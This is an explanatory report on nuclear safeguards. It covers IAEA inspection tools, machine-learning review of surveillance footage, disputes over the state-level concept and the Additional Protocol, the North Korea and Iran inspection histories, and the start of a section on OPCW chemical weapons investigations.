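Cameras and detectors can now transmit their data remotely to the IAEA in Vienna or to a regional office, so inspectors no longer have to travel to collect it. Staff also notice failing equipment sooner. The data helped the agency keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine when the war made it hard for inspectors to reach some facilities. The IAEA reports that its surveillance systems, detectors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The agency calculates that figure from breakdowns, so the figure measures equipment reliability, not the chance of catching a diversion.

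Each instrument requires something different from the inspected state.

| Instrument | What the state has to allow |
|---|---|
| Cameras and unattended detectors | Installation at agreed places in its plants |
| Remote data transmission | A connection that carries data out of the plant |
| Seals | Sealing of agreed containers and equipment |
| Swipe samples | Entry for inspectors, who may sample where they already have access |
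| Commercial satellite images | Nothing |
| Open-source collection | Nothing |

Even a willing state can take years to work out the details. Canada and the agency have a joint project to improve the equipment at Canadian reactors and their fuel stores. By mid-2025 they had finished installing cameras at one site but were still discussing the equipment for others and who would pay for it. A state that changes its mind can also remove the equipment, as Iran did with agency cameras.

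### Swipe samples

An inspector takes a swipe sample by wiping a surface with a small cotton cloth. Nuclear work releases tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If an owner has declared that a plant enriches uranium only to 5 per cent, particles enriched to 40 per cent give inspectors reason to doubt the declaration.

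Unlike material accountancy, swipe samples can reveal work that a state left out of its reports, even when all declared material is accounted for. They gave inspectors much more information without requiring a new right of entry under a comprehensive agreement. The Additional Protocol later allowed sampling in many more places.

Second-hand equipment can carry dust from its previous owner, so a particle does not always prove that the plant did the work. The analysis therefore has to withstand a challenge from the state. The IAEA uses its own laboratory near Vienna and a network of 26 qualified laboratories in member states, including China, Russia and the United States, and regularly compares their results. Some of these laboratories are developing ways to determine a particle's age, which would help to show whether it came from recent work.

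### Satellites and open sources

Commercial satellites let the agency see places its inspectors cannot enter. It buys the images like any other customer and does not need the consent of the state photographed. Some satellites carry radar, which works through cloud and at night, and others return to the same site often enough to follow construction. Analysts can now choose images directly from a supplier's online catalogue.

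They also collect trade data, scientific papers, news and other public material, and compare it with what the state has declared. An article about a new uranium laboratory, for example, might lead them to look for the building in satellite images and then ask the government about it. If the answer does not satisfy them, they still need a legal right to go there, so satellites and open sources have expanded the agency's information much more than its access.

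In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024, the IAEA counted over 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

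### Machine learning in the review of evidence

At one picture every ten minutes, 1,400 cameras would produce about 200,000 pictures a day. Inspectors have long used motion detection to pick out the pictures worth examining, but it reacts to any movement, including a worker walking past. At some facilities, reviewing a month of video takes an inspector several days, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021).

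The agency and two American laboratories tried to train software to recognise the heavy casks that carry spent fuel. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which a neural network had to locate each cask in 475 surveillance images. The network reached a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent. This score also accounts for false detections, so it is not the percentage of casks found. The team also had early success with a second kind of network, which used video clips to recognise when a cask entered or left a pool.

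Later work focused on CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, where inspectors take especially long to follow casks from the pond to dry storage. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, found the new models "far superior" to motion detection in tests. The models run automatically on the agency's servers as data arrives from remote cameras. The software flags likely cask movements and fills in part of a report, and an inspector then interprets the flagged events.

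By June 2025 the agency had authorised this method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, so it was in use, but only at a small fraction of the sites under safeguards. EURATOM's inspectors are introducing a separate tool. Its developer claims in the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that the tool cuts events for manual review by 98 per cent and misses nothing important.

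Fuel stores differ so much that a model trained at one may fail at another. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, 2026) describes a way around this, in which inspectors train a small model for each camera and each area of interest. A general vision model does most of the image processing, so the small model only has to detect whether an image shows the activity in question. The system also saves people time by choosing which examples they should label.

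None of these figures measures how well the software would catch an operator who was trying to deceive it. Inspectors have plenty of footage of ordinary cask movements but very little of real diversions. A model trained to recognize casks might ignore fuel removed in another container, whereas simple motion detection would have flagged the movement. Inspectors can reduce this risk by also checking a random sample of the images the software did not flag.

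Machine learning also collects written material from open sources and suggests which items matter most. An analyst validates them before they count as relevant to safeguards. Another tool reads paper declarations so that staff do not have to type them in. The safeguards department also uses a chatbot for administrative support. Its large language model runs offline to protect confidential data.

Member states have had little reason to object. In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), Australia thanked the agency for information about its use of AI and supported further use "in a responsible and secure manner". Inspectors and analysts still draw the conclusions, and the Board still decides on non-compliance. But if software reduces 1,000 events to 20, it has in effect classed the other 980 as harmless,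 and nobody may ever look at them. Some judgement can therefore pass to software without any government having voted on it.

### From facilities to whole states

For its first decades the agency planned inspections facility by facility. From 1991 it followed the Safeguards Criteria, which specified in detail what inspectors had to do at each type of plant, so similar reactors in different countries received much the same inspection. Staff then drew a conclusion for each material balance area within a plant.

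States could easily check that such a system treated them alike, but countries with large nuclear industries complained of too many inspections. Larrimore, who helped write the Criteria, acknowledges that they suited states that meant to keep their obligations but were not enough for cases such as Iraq and North Korea.

After 1997 the agency began drawing a "broader conclusion" about some states that had the Additional Protocol. This means it has found no sign of diverted material or undeclared nuclear activities anywhere in the country. These states could then receive a lighter mix of routine inspections, which gave states a reason to let the agency judge them as a whole.

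The state-level concept went further by having IAEA staff consider all of a country's nuclear activities and capabilities together when planning its safeguards, within the limits of its safeguards agreement. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, by the safeguards specialists Bytchkov and Carlson, dates the concept's introduction to 2004. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that the older checks were mostly quantitative, while the newer analysis of all available information gives qualitative results.

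The planning starts from the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb. For example, a country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant could remove spent fuel from a reactor, build a secret plant and separate the plutonium there. Agency staff estimate how long each step would take, given the country's industry and expertise. They class the whole path as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five years, and long term if more than five.

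They then decide how likely the agency should be to detect activity on each path, setting higher targets for short paths and those involving the most sensitive material. The resulting plan, called a state-level approach, might rely on cameras, seals and inspections at the reactor for the spent fuel. For the secret plant, it might rely on satellite images, trade data and, where the Additional Protocol is in force, visits to other sites.

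Two countries with identical reactors can now receive different inspections. If one also has a reprocessing plant, it could turn spent fuel into weapons material much faster, so inspectors have reason to watch its fuel more closely. Tailoring inspections this way focuses them where a diversion would be most dangerous, but it also requires staff to make an assessment they can justify to a suspicious government.

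### The dispute from 2012 to 2014

The staff at first used the concept mainly for states with a broader conclusion. By 2012 they planned to extend it to every state with a safeguards agreement, and Russia objected. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and other countries also had doubts.

Russia complained that the staff were changing the safeguards system without the Board's permission. The agency's lawyers could answer that comprehensive agreements already covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, and that INFCIRC/153 let inspectors consider the state's fuel cycle when setting the intensity of routine inspections. The staff had a good case based on the text of the agreements, but a government could have accepted that text in the 1970s without expecting the agency to assess the country as a whole.

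Another objection was that the new method left too much to opinion. Under uniform criteria, every state had known what to expect, whereas an assessment of a whole state might reflect how friendly its government was with the agency's main funders. Governments had liked material accountancy partly because it avoided such judgements.

Russia also distrusted information from other governments' intelligence services, which an accused state might be unable to examine or rebut. In November 2011 the agency had published a detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons research that drew partly on such information, and Russia had criticised it. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia had little to fear for its own plants, so it was probably more concerned about who would influence the agency's judgements of other countries.

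In September 2012 the General Conference asked the staff to explain the concept to the Board. Their report of August 2013, GOV/2013/38, left many governments unsatisfied, so the staff held a series of meetings with member states and produced a much longer document, GOV/2014/41, a year later. In it they promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or for the agency. They also limited the differences between states that they would consider to six factors:

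- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the quality of its national system of accounting for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use particular safeguards measures there
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the state

Most of these are fairly easy to check, though reasonable people could disagree about how well a state has cooperated. In September 2014 the Board took note of the document, which meant that it neither approved the concept nor stopped it. The staff could continue, and Russia did not have to endorse their work. The staff had kept their method, and the objectors had gained a written account of it and a limit on what could influence it.

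The new instruments had caused much less trouble than state-wide evaluation, partly because a state keeps some control over them. It can negotiate where a camera goes, watch an inspector take a sample, and produce its own measurements if it disputes the result. It has no such control over an analyst's view of what the evidence means for the country as a whole. Satellite images and open sources fall between the two. Few governments objected to the agency buying satellite images, but information from outside the inspected state became much more sensitive once the staff used it to judge that state.

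### The practice since 2014

The transition was slow, and Carlson and colleagues still considered it incomplete in 2020. In 2019 the staff had begun a project to make their plans more consistent across countries, and they finished revising the procedure in 2024. They now use standard estimates of how long a secret plant would take to process enough material for one weapon. Experts from member states helped develop these estimates. Russia and Brazil were among the countries that supported the work, although both had questioned the concept a decade earlier.

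By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the revised procedure to write or update plans for 45 states, all of which had the Additional Protocol and a broader conclusion. According to a statement to the Board published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, 75 states had a broader conclusion and another 63 with the protocol were still waiting for one. The agency next intends to adapt the procedure for states without the broader conclusion, including those that have refused the protocol. These cases are harder because the staff have less information about the states and the governments may be less willing to trust the result.

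The concept has not so far brought the large increase in inspections that some feared. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of the states under the revised procedure, and rose slightly for a few. A small team of specialists drafts each plan, several levels of managers and a committee review it, and the head of the safeguards department approves it. The staff consult the state about the practical arrangements, but the state does not approve the assessment they are based on.

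The agency can also put pressure on a state by declining to reach a conclusion about it. Until 2024, a "small quantities protocol" suspended most of Saudi Arabia's safeguards obligations, and many other states with little nuclear material have one. The original version also suspends the agency's right to inspect. The Board revised the text in 2005, but the new version applies only to states that agree to it. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old one, and the agency now draws no safeguards conclusion for them. Six states gave up or amended the old text in the year to June 2025. One of them, Saudi Arabia, had a separate reason, since it was preparing to start its first research reactor.

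## States that refused or withdrew wider inspection

The IAEA can buy satellite images and revise its inspection plans without a state's permission, but it can regularly visit undeclared places only if the state accepts the Additional Protocol. Most states have accepted it, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and several others with nuclear facilities have not. North Korea and Iran each let inspectors in and later shut them out. Their cases show how much authority an inspectorate keeps when a government tries to take it back.

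### Which states are outside the protocol

At the end of 2025, 138 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey. Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, raising the total to 140.

| Group | States | What the IAEA may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | 140 | All peaceful nuclear material, with wider access to look for undeclared activities |
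| Comprehensive agreement only | 46 | All peaceful nuclear material, with routine access to declared places |
| No agreement yet (Equatorial Guinea, South Sudan) | 2 | Nothing |
| Nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | 5 | Facilities chosen from those the state has offered |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Named facilities and materials |
| North Korea | 1 | Nothing in practice since 2009 |

Most of the 46 states without the protocol have no nuclear facilities. The ten that do are Algeria, Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Algeria, Belarus, Iran and Malaysia have signed the protocol without bringing it into force. Saudi Arabia has negotiated narrower terms with the United States instead.

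The five nuclear-weapon states decide what to offer for inspection and may later withdraw material from safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions about only ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. These states and India also have Additional Protocols, but NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that their versions "vary significantly" from the model. Israel and Pakistan have no Additional Protocol.

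### The exemption for states with little material

In the 1970s the IAEA began offering small quantities protocols to states that had very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. Samoa, for example, had almost nothing for inspectors to count. The original text suspended inspections and excused these states from sending an initial report on their material.

This saved both sides effort, but the agency could not check whether a state still qualified. A government could also start building a reactor without telling the agency until six months before the first fuel went in.

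The version the Board adopted in 2005 restores the requirement for an initial report and the right to inspect. States that have a nuclear facility, or have decided to build one, are not eligible for it.

The agency had to exchange letters with each government to replace its existing small quantities protocol. By the end of 2025, 88 of the 101 states with an active protocol had the new version. The other 13 included Bhutan, Myanmar, Nepal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen.

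The IAEA draws no safeguards conclusion for states with the old text. This has little effect on a small island state, and most of the remaining governments probably have few officials to spare for the paperwork. The lack of a conclusion matters more in Myanmar, because it has agreed with Russia to build a small nuclear power station.

### Why Brazil and Argentina refuse

At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil called Additional Protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said comprehensive agreements remain the standard the treaty requires. It also objected to strengthening inspection while the nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm. India made a similar complaint about unequal duties in the 1950s, but Brazil is an NPT member whose constitution rules out nuclear weapons.

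Brazil also argues that it already accepts two sets of inspectors. ABACC, the joint inspectorate it founded with Argentina in 1991, works alongside the IAEA under an agreement among the two countries and the two agencies. For ABACC, each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. A neighbour and former rival may well notice things that a distant agency would miss.

Brazil says the system works, citing the IAEA's repeated conclusion that no declared material has been diverted. That conclusion does not cover undeclared material, and this gap matters because Brazil's armed forces ran a secret enrichment programme before ABACC existed.

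Brazil also wants to keep its nuclear technology secret. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design, and Brazil and the IAEA took months to agree on how inspectors could verify the plant without seeing the machines. Brazil's navy is now developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which Brazil says will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. Since 2022 Brazil has been negotiating special procedures that would let the IAEA confirm that nobody has diverted the fuel, while protecting the submarine's technology.

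These secrets are real, but Brazil does not have to reject the protocol to protect them. The model text allows "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment or keep inspectors out of particular rooms if it offers other ways to answer their questions. Australia has had the protocol in force since 1997. Like Brazil, it plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines and is discussing a comparable arrangement with the agency, according to its Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

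Argentina has no such submarine under construction and has been less openly hostile to the protocol, but Brazil's refusal makes it harder for Argentina to accept. ABACC depends on the two neighbours accepting the same inspections. If Argentina signed alone, the IAEA could search for undeclared work in Argentina but not in Brazil.

### Egypt's objection

Egypt's main complaint is that Israel has never joined the NPT and keeps its Dimona reactor closed to the IAEA. In a submission to the United Nations, Egypt called this "a dangerous imbalance in the region". Its foreign ministry also complained of double standards before the IAEA's 2025 General Conference, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt advocates for NPT to include all Middle East countries ‘without exception’* (2025). Egypt has long been unwilling to accept the Additional Protocol while Israel stays outside the treaty.

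Egypt is right that the rules bear unequally on Egypt and Israel. But withholding the protocol to put pressure on Israel has achieved nothing visible in almost thirty years, and it has deprived Egypt's other neighbours of assurance about Egyptian activities. The United Arab Emirates faces the same imbalance but ratified the protocol. In 2025 the UAE Mission to the UN called the protocol "indispensable" for credible assurances against undeclared activities.

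### Whether the protocol has become the standard

The EU told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that a comprehensive agreement together with the protocol is "the current verification standard under the NPT". Brazil had said a month earlier that the comprehensive agreement alone was the standard. Both can cite the record of the 2010 NPT review conference, which encouraged all members to adopt the protocol but treated adoption as each state's sovereign decision.

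Brazil has the better reading of the law. According to a United Nations record, a group of states warned at an earlier NPT meeting that the IAEA would damage its credibility if it tried to turn voluntary measures into legal duties. But the EU is right that inspectors need the protocol, because in countries without it the agency cannot give the same assurance about undeclared activities, however cooperative the government is.

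Members have not settled the matter since 2010, because the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. Two smaller treaties have gone further. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Central Asia requires its members to adopt the protocol. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires members to keep at least the safeguards they had when it took effect in January 2021, so a member that already had the protocol then may not return to a comprehensive agreement alone.

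That clause legally bars members from reducing the inspection they have already accepted. At the end of 2025 it applied to the treaty's 74 members, 53 of which had the protocol. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, and neither have Argentina, Egypt or Iran. Brazil has signed but not ratified.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the agreement did not take effect until April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity, and said it had separated all of it from damaged reactor fuel in one operation in 1990.

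Inspectors took swipe samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories used them to work out when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year and about 14 per cent in the first three, so the amount of americium shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was separated.

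The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it declared, but the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

Inspectors could have answered that question with more waste samples. American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon where North Korea appeared to have stored waste and then tried to hide it. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and refused to admit inspectors.

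In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both places. The agency had carried out one in Romania the year before at the new government's invitation, but had never demanded one from an unwilling state. American officials showed the satellite images to the Board in a closed meeting, and the Board backed Blix.

North Korea replied on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider and to admit the inspectors. China abstained, and the Council imposed no sanctions. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

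The IAEA never got its special inspection in North Korea. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel too quickly for inspectors to record where each rod had been, which destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made earlier. The IAEA's Board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea in June, and North Korea withdrew from the agency, though not from the NPT.

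### A freeze in place of an inspection

Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea stopped its reactor and reprocessing plant in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two modern power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The agreement allowed them to investigate the missing plutonium only after a significant part of the new reactors was built.

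This arrangement gave the agency less authority than the safeguards agreement did, since North Korea could postpone inspections it already owed. But for eight years the arrangement let inspectors confirm that nobody was reprocessing the spent fuel stored at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for several weapons.

The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993.

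The Board reported the case to the Security Council again in February, which again did nothing at first. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal involving aid and left for good in April 2009.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had held the right to special inspections on paper since 1971. In 1993 it had sound scientific evidence and the support of its Board of Governors, but North Korea was still able to refuse a special inspection because members of the UN Security Council would not agree to impose a serious penalty. The IAEA has not formally demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since then.

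### Iran's provisional protocol, 2003–2006

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The United States wanted to send the case to the Security Council. To avoid that, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol.

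Iran signed in December and applied the protocol provisionally, which the model text allows before a state ratifies. Inspectors could then visit workshops that made centrifuge parts and other places outside the declared nuclear sites. But Iran's parliament never ratified the protocol, so the government could end these rights by sending a letter.

In February 2006 the IAEA's Board decided to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded within days by ending the wider access that the threat of referral had helped to obtain. In 2007 Iran also stopped applying a rule that it must tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule by itself. In 2009 Western governments revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

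The table shows how often the terms of inspection in Iran have changed.

| Period | Terms of inspection in Iran |
|---|---|
| 1974 to December 2003 | Comprehensive agreement |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Comprehensive agreement and provisional protocol |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Comprehensive agreement |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Comprehensive agreement, provisional protocol and the nuclear deal's extra monitoring |
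| February 2021 to June 2025 | Comprehensive agreement, with some of the deal's cameras still in place until June 2022 |
| Since June 2025 | Comprehensive agreement still in force, but no access to the bombed sites |

### The extra access of the 2015 nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted wider inspection and limits on enrichment, and in return the others lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. From January 2016 Iran again applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, and it was to seek ratification within eight years.

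The deal also gave the IAEA rights that no protocol contains. Inspectors could track uranium from the mill onwards for 25 years and monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years. Electronic instruments measured enrichment continuously, and inspectors had daily access to Natanz.

If the agency suspected secret work at a military base and could not settle the matter with Iran within 14 days, a commission of the eight participants had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, China and Russia could not block a visit together. Opponents of the deal criticized the 24-day limit because they feared Iran could clean up a site in that time. Swipe samples could still have revealed traces of uranium, but Iran might have been able to hide other kinds of weapons work.

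The participants designed the penalty, which diplomats called "snapback", so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. If a participant complained of a serious failure to meet commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Vetoing that vote would restore the sanctions.

### How the deal's inspections ended

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019 but kept the inspections in place until a law, passed after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, required the government to cut them back.

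Iran ended the wider inspections in stages, so accounts differ on when they stopped. It stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021. Some cameras went on recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the footage. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared places, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment.

Besides losing future access, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had built or where they all were, because its record had gaps. Later inspections could not fully replace the missing footage.

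Ordinary safeguards still applied to declared nuclear material. Inspectors could thus report that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent and how much it had. By the agency's estimate the stock had reached 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began in June 2025. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235:

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kilograms

At 25 kilograms per significant quantity, that is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched the material further. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has given the same number, while stressing that it does not mean Iran has a weapon.

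### War and the missing uranium

The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left the country.

Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

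Iran and the agency agreed on 9 September 2025 on how inspections might resume. Britain, France and Germany had started the snapback process less than two weeks earlier. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, the three countries had offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and held talks with Washington. On 19 September, four members of the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief and nine voted against. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

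The mechanism worked as intended, but it did not bring the inspectors back to the bombed sites. Iran and Russia also rejected its legal effect, which gave Russia a stated reason not to enforce the sanctions.

Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites for a time, according to the IAEA's November 2025 statement to the Board. That month the Board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The war damaged more nuclear facilities.

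In June 2026 the Board again demanded that Iran grant access and account for the uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). The Board made the referral in September. Grossi told the Council on 27 October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto new sanctions.

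### The dispute at the Board in November 2026

Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was openly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, but it declared a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the interruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim.

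Iran also feared that information given to inspectors might reach its enemies. It protested against an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to protect the confidentiality of its work.

Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement on 19 November, they said the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken series of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. The four governments also cited Grossi as saying that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

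The Western governments have the stronger legal case. Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force, and the EU maintains that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". Damage to a building might justify delaying a visit, but it does not explain why Iran has withheld a written report on where the uranium is. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. In the three months before the November meeting, they visited only the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

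Iran's security argument is harder to dismiss, because a report that gave the location of the uranium could help someone bomb it. Two of the governments most interested in that location had attacked Iran twice in nine months. Brazil, which has no stake in Iran's programme, warned the NPT conference that if safeguarded plants become legitimate targets, the logic of verification "would be gravely weakened". Other governments may now hesitate to accept inspections that would reveal the location of their facilities to a potential attacker.

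The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran was thus using inspections it was already obliged to allow as a bargaining chip, much as North Korea had done in 1994.

### Attempts to restrict withdrawal

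A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a government that leaves the treaty can claim that inspectors must leave too. Some Iranian politicians called for withdrawal after the 2025 bombing, but Iran had not left the treaty by late 2026.

Since North Korea's exit, Japan, South Korea and several Western governments have tried to make withdrawal harder. In 2025, for example, the Vienna Group of Ten presented a proposal to keep safeguards on any nuclear material a state had acquired while it was a member. Item-specific agreements already work similarly, because they can outlast the supply contract that led to them.

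The proposed conditions on withdrawal would stop a state from building up a civilian programme under the treaty and then turning it to weapons without inspectors present. Brazil and the non-aligned countries oppose tighter conditions, saying that every member has a right to withdraw, and China and Russia are cautious. Members could not even agree on how to describe the two current cases, Iran and North Korea. According to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026), negotiators had removed Iran's non-compliance and every mention of North Korea from the draft declaration before the 2026 conference failed.

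### Whom voluntary inspection misses

About three-quarters of states without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol. The share is higher among those with nuclear facilities, where 54 of 64 have it in force. These include Japan, South Korea and Germany, which could all build nuclear weapons if they chose to. Voluntary acceptance therefore extends well beyond countries with nothing to hide or protect.

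The Additional Protocol has done less well with the states that gave inspectors most cause for concern. Of the eight that IAEA staff had reported for violations by 2015, Iraq, Libya, Romania and South Korea now have it in force, while Egypt, Iran, North Korea and Syria do not. Romania accepted it after a revolution, Libya after giving up its weapons programme and Iraq after an invasion removed its government, so political change came before wider inspection in all three.

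Ratification appears to make states less likely to withdraw. No state is known to have renounced the protocol after bringing it into force, whereas Iran twice ended a provisional arrangement. But a government that expects to want secrecy again can decline to ratify, as Iran did, and the agency cannot compel it to.

Outside powers have responded to these refusals with payments, sanctions and force. Payments to North Korea kept inspectors at Yongbyon for eight years, and sanctions relief gave inspectors unusually wide access in Iran for five. Bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but by November 2026 it had left the IAEA unable to locate or count uranium that its inspectors had measured regularly until June 2025.

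## Chemical weapons inspectors and the power to name a culprit

A government can decline the Additional Protocol. In June 2018, however, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and the decision applied to Syria even though Syria had voted against it. But the majority could not get the investigators into the country, and they worked from outside for more than five years.

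### What inspectors could do before 2018

The OPCW, based in The Hague, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and 193 states belonged to it in 2018. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 of them form the Executive Council. The inspectors and other staff work in the Technical Secretariat.

Members must declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them while inspectors watch. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a SIPRI survey of 2018, Iraq, Libya, Russia and Syria had destroyed their declared stocks by that year. Inspectors could confirm that a stockpile was gone only if its owner had declared it.

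The convention provides for challenge inspections to investigate suspicions about undeclared weapons. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site's perimeter.

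No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria. A government that demands one has to explain its suspicions, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the government has embarrassed itself and helped to clear the accused.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Reports of further attacks, many involving chlorine, soon followed. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not to identify who had used them. It could report that a chlorine cylinder had fallen on a town, but could not say whose helicopter had dropped it, even though the rebels had no helicopters.

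### The joint mechanism and the Russian vetoes

The UN Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 by creating the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators. Russia, Syria's main ally, voted in favour.

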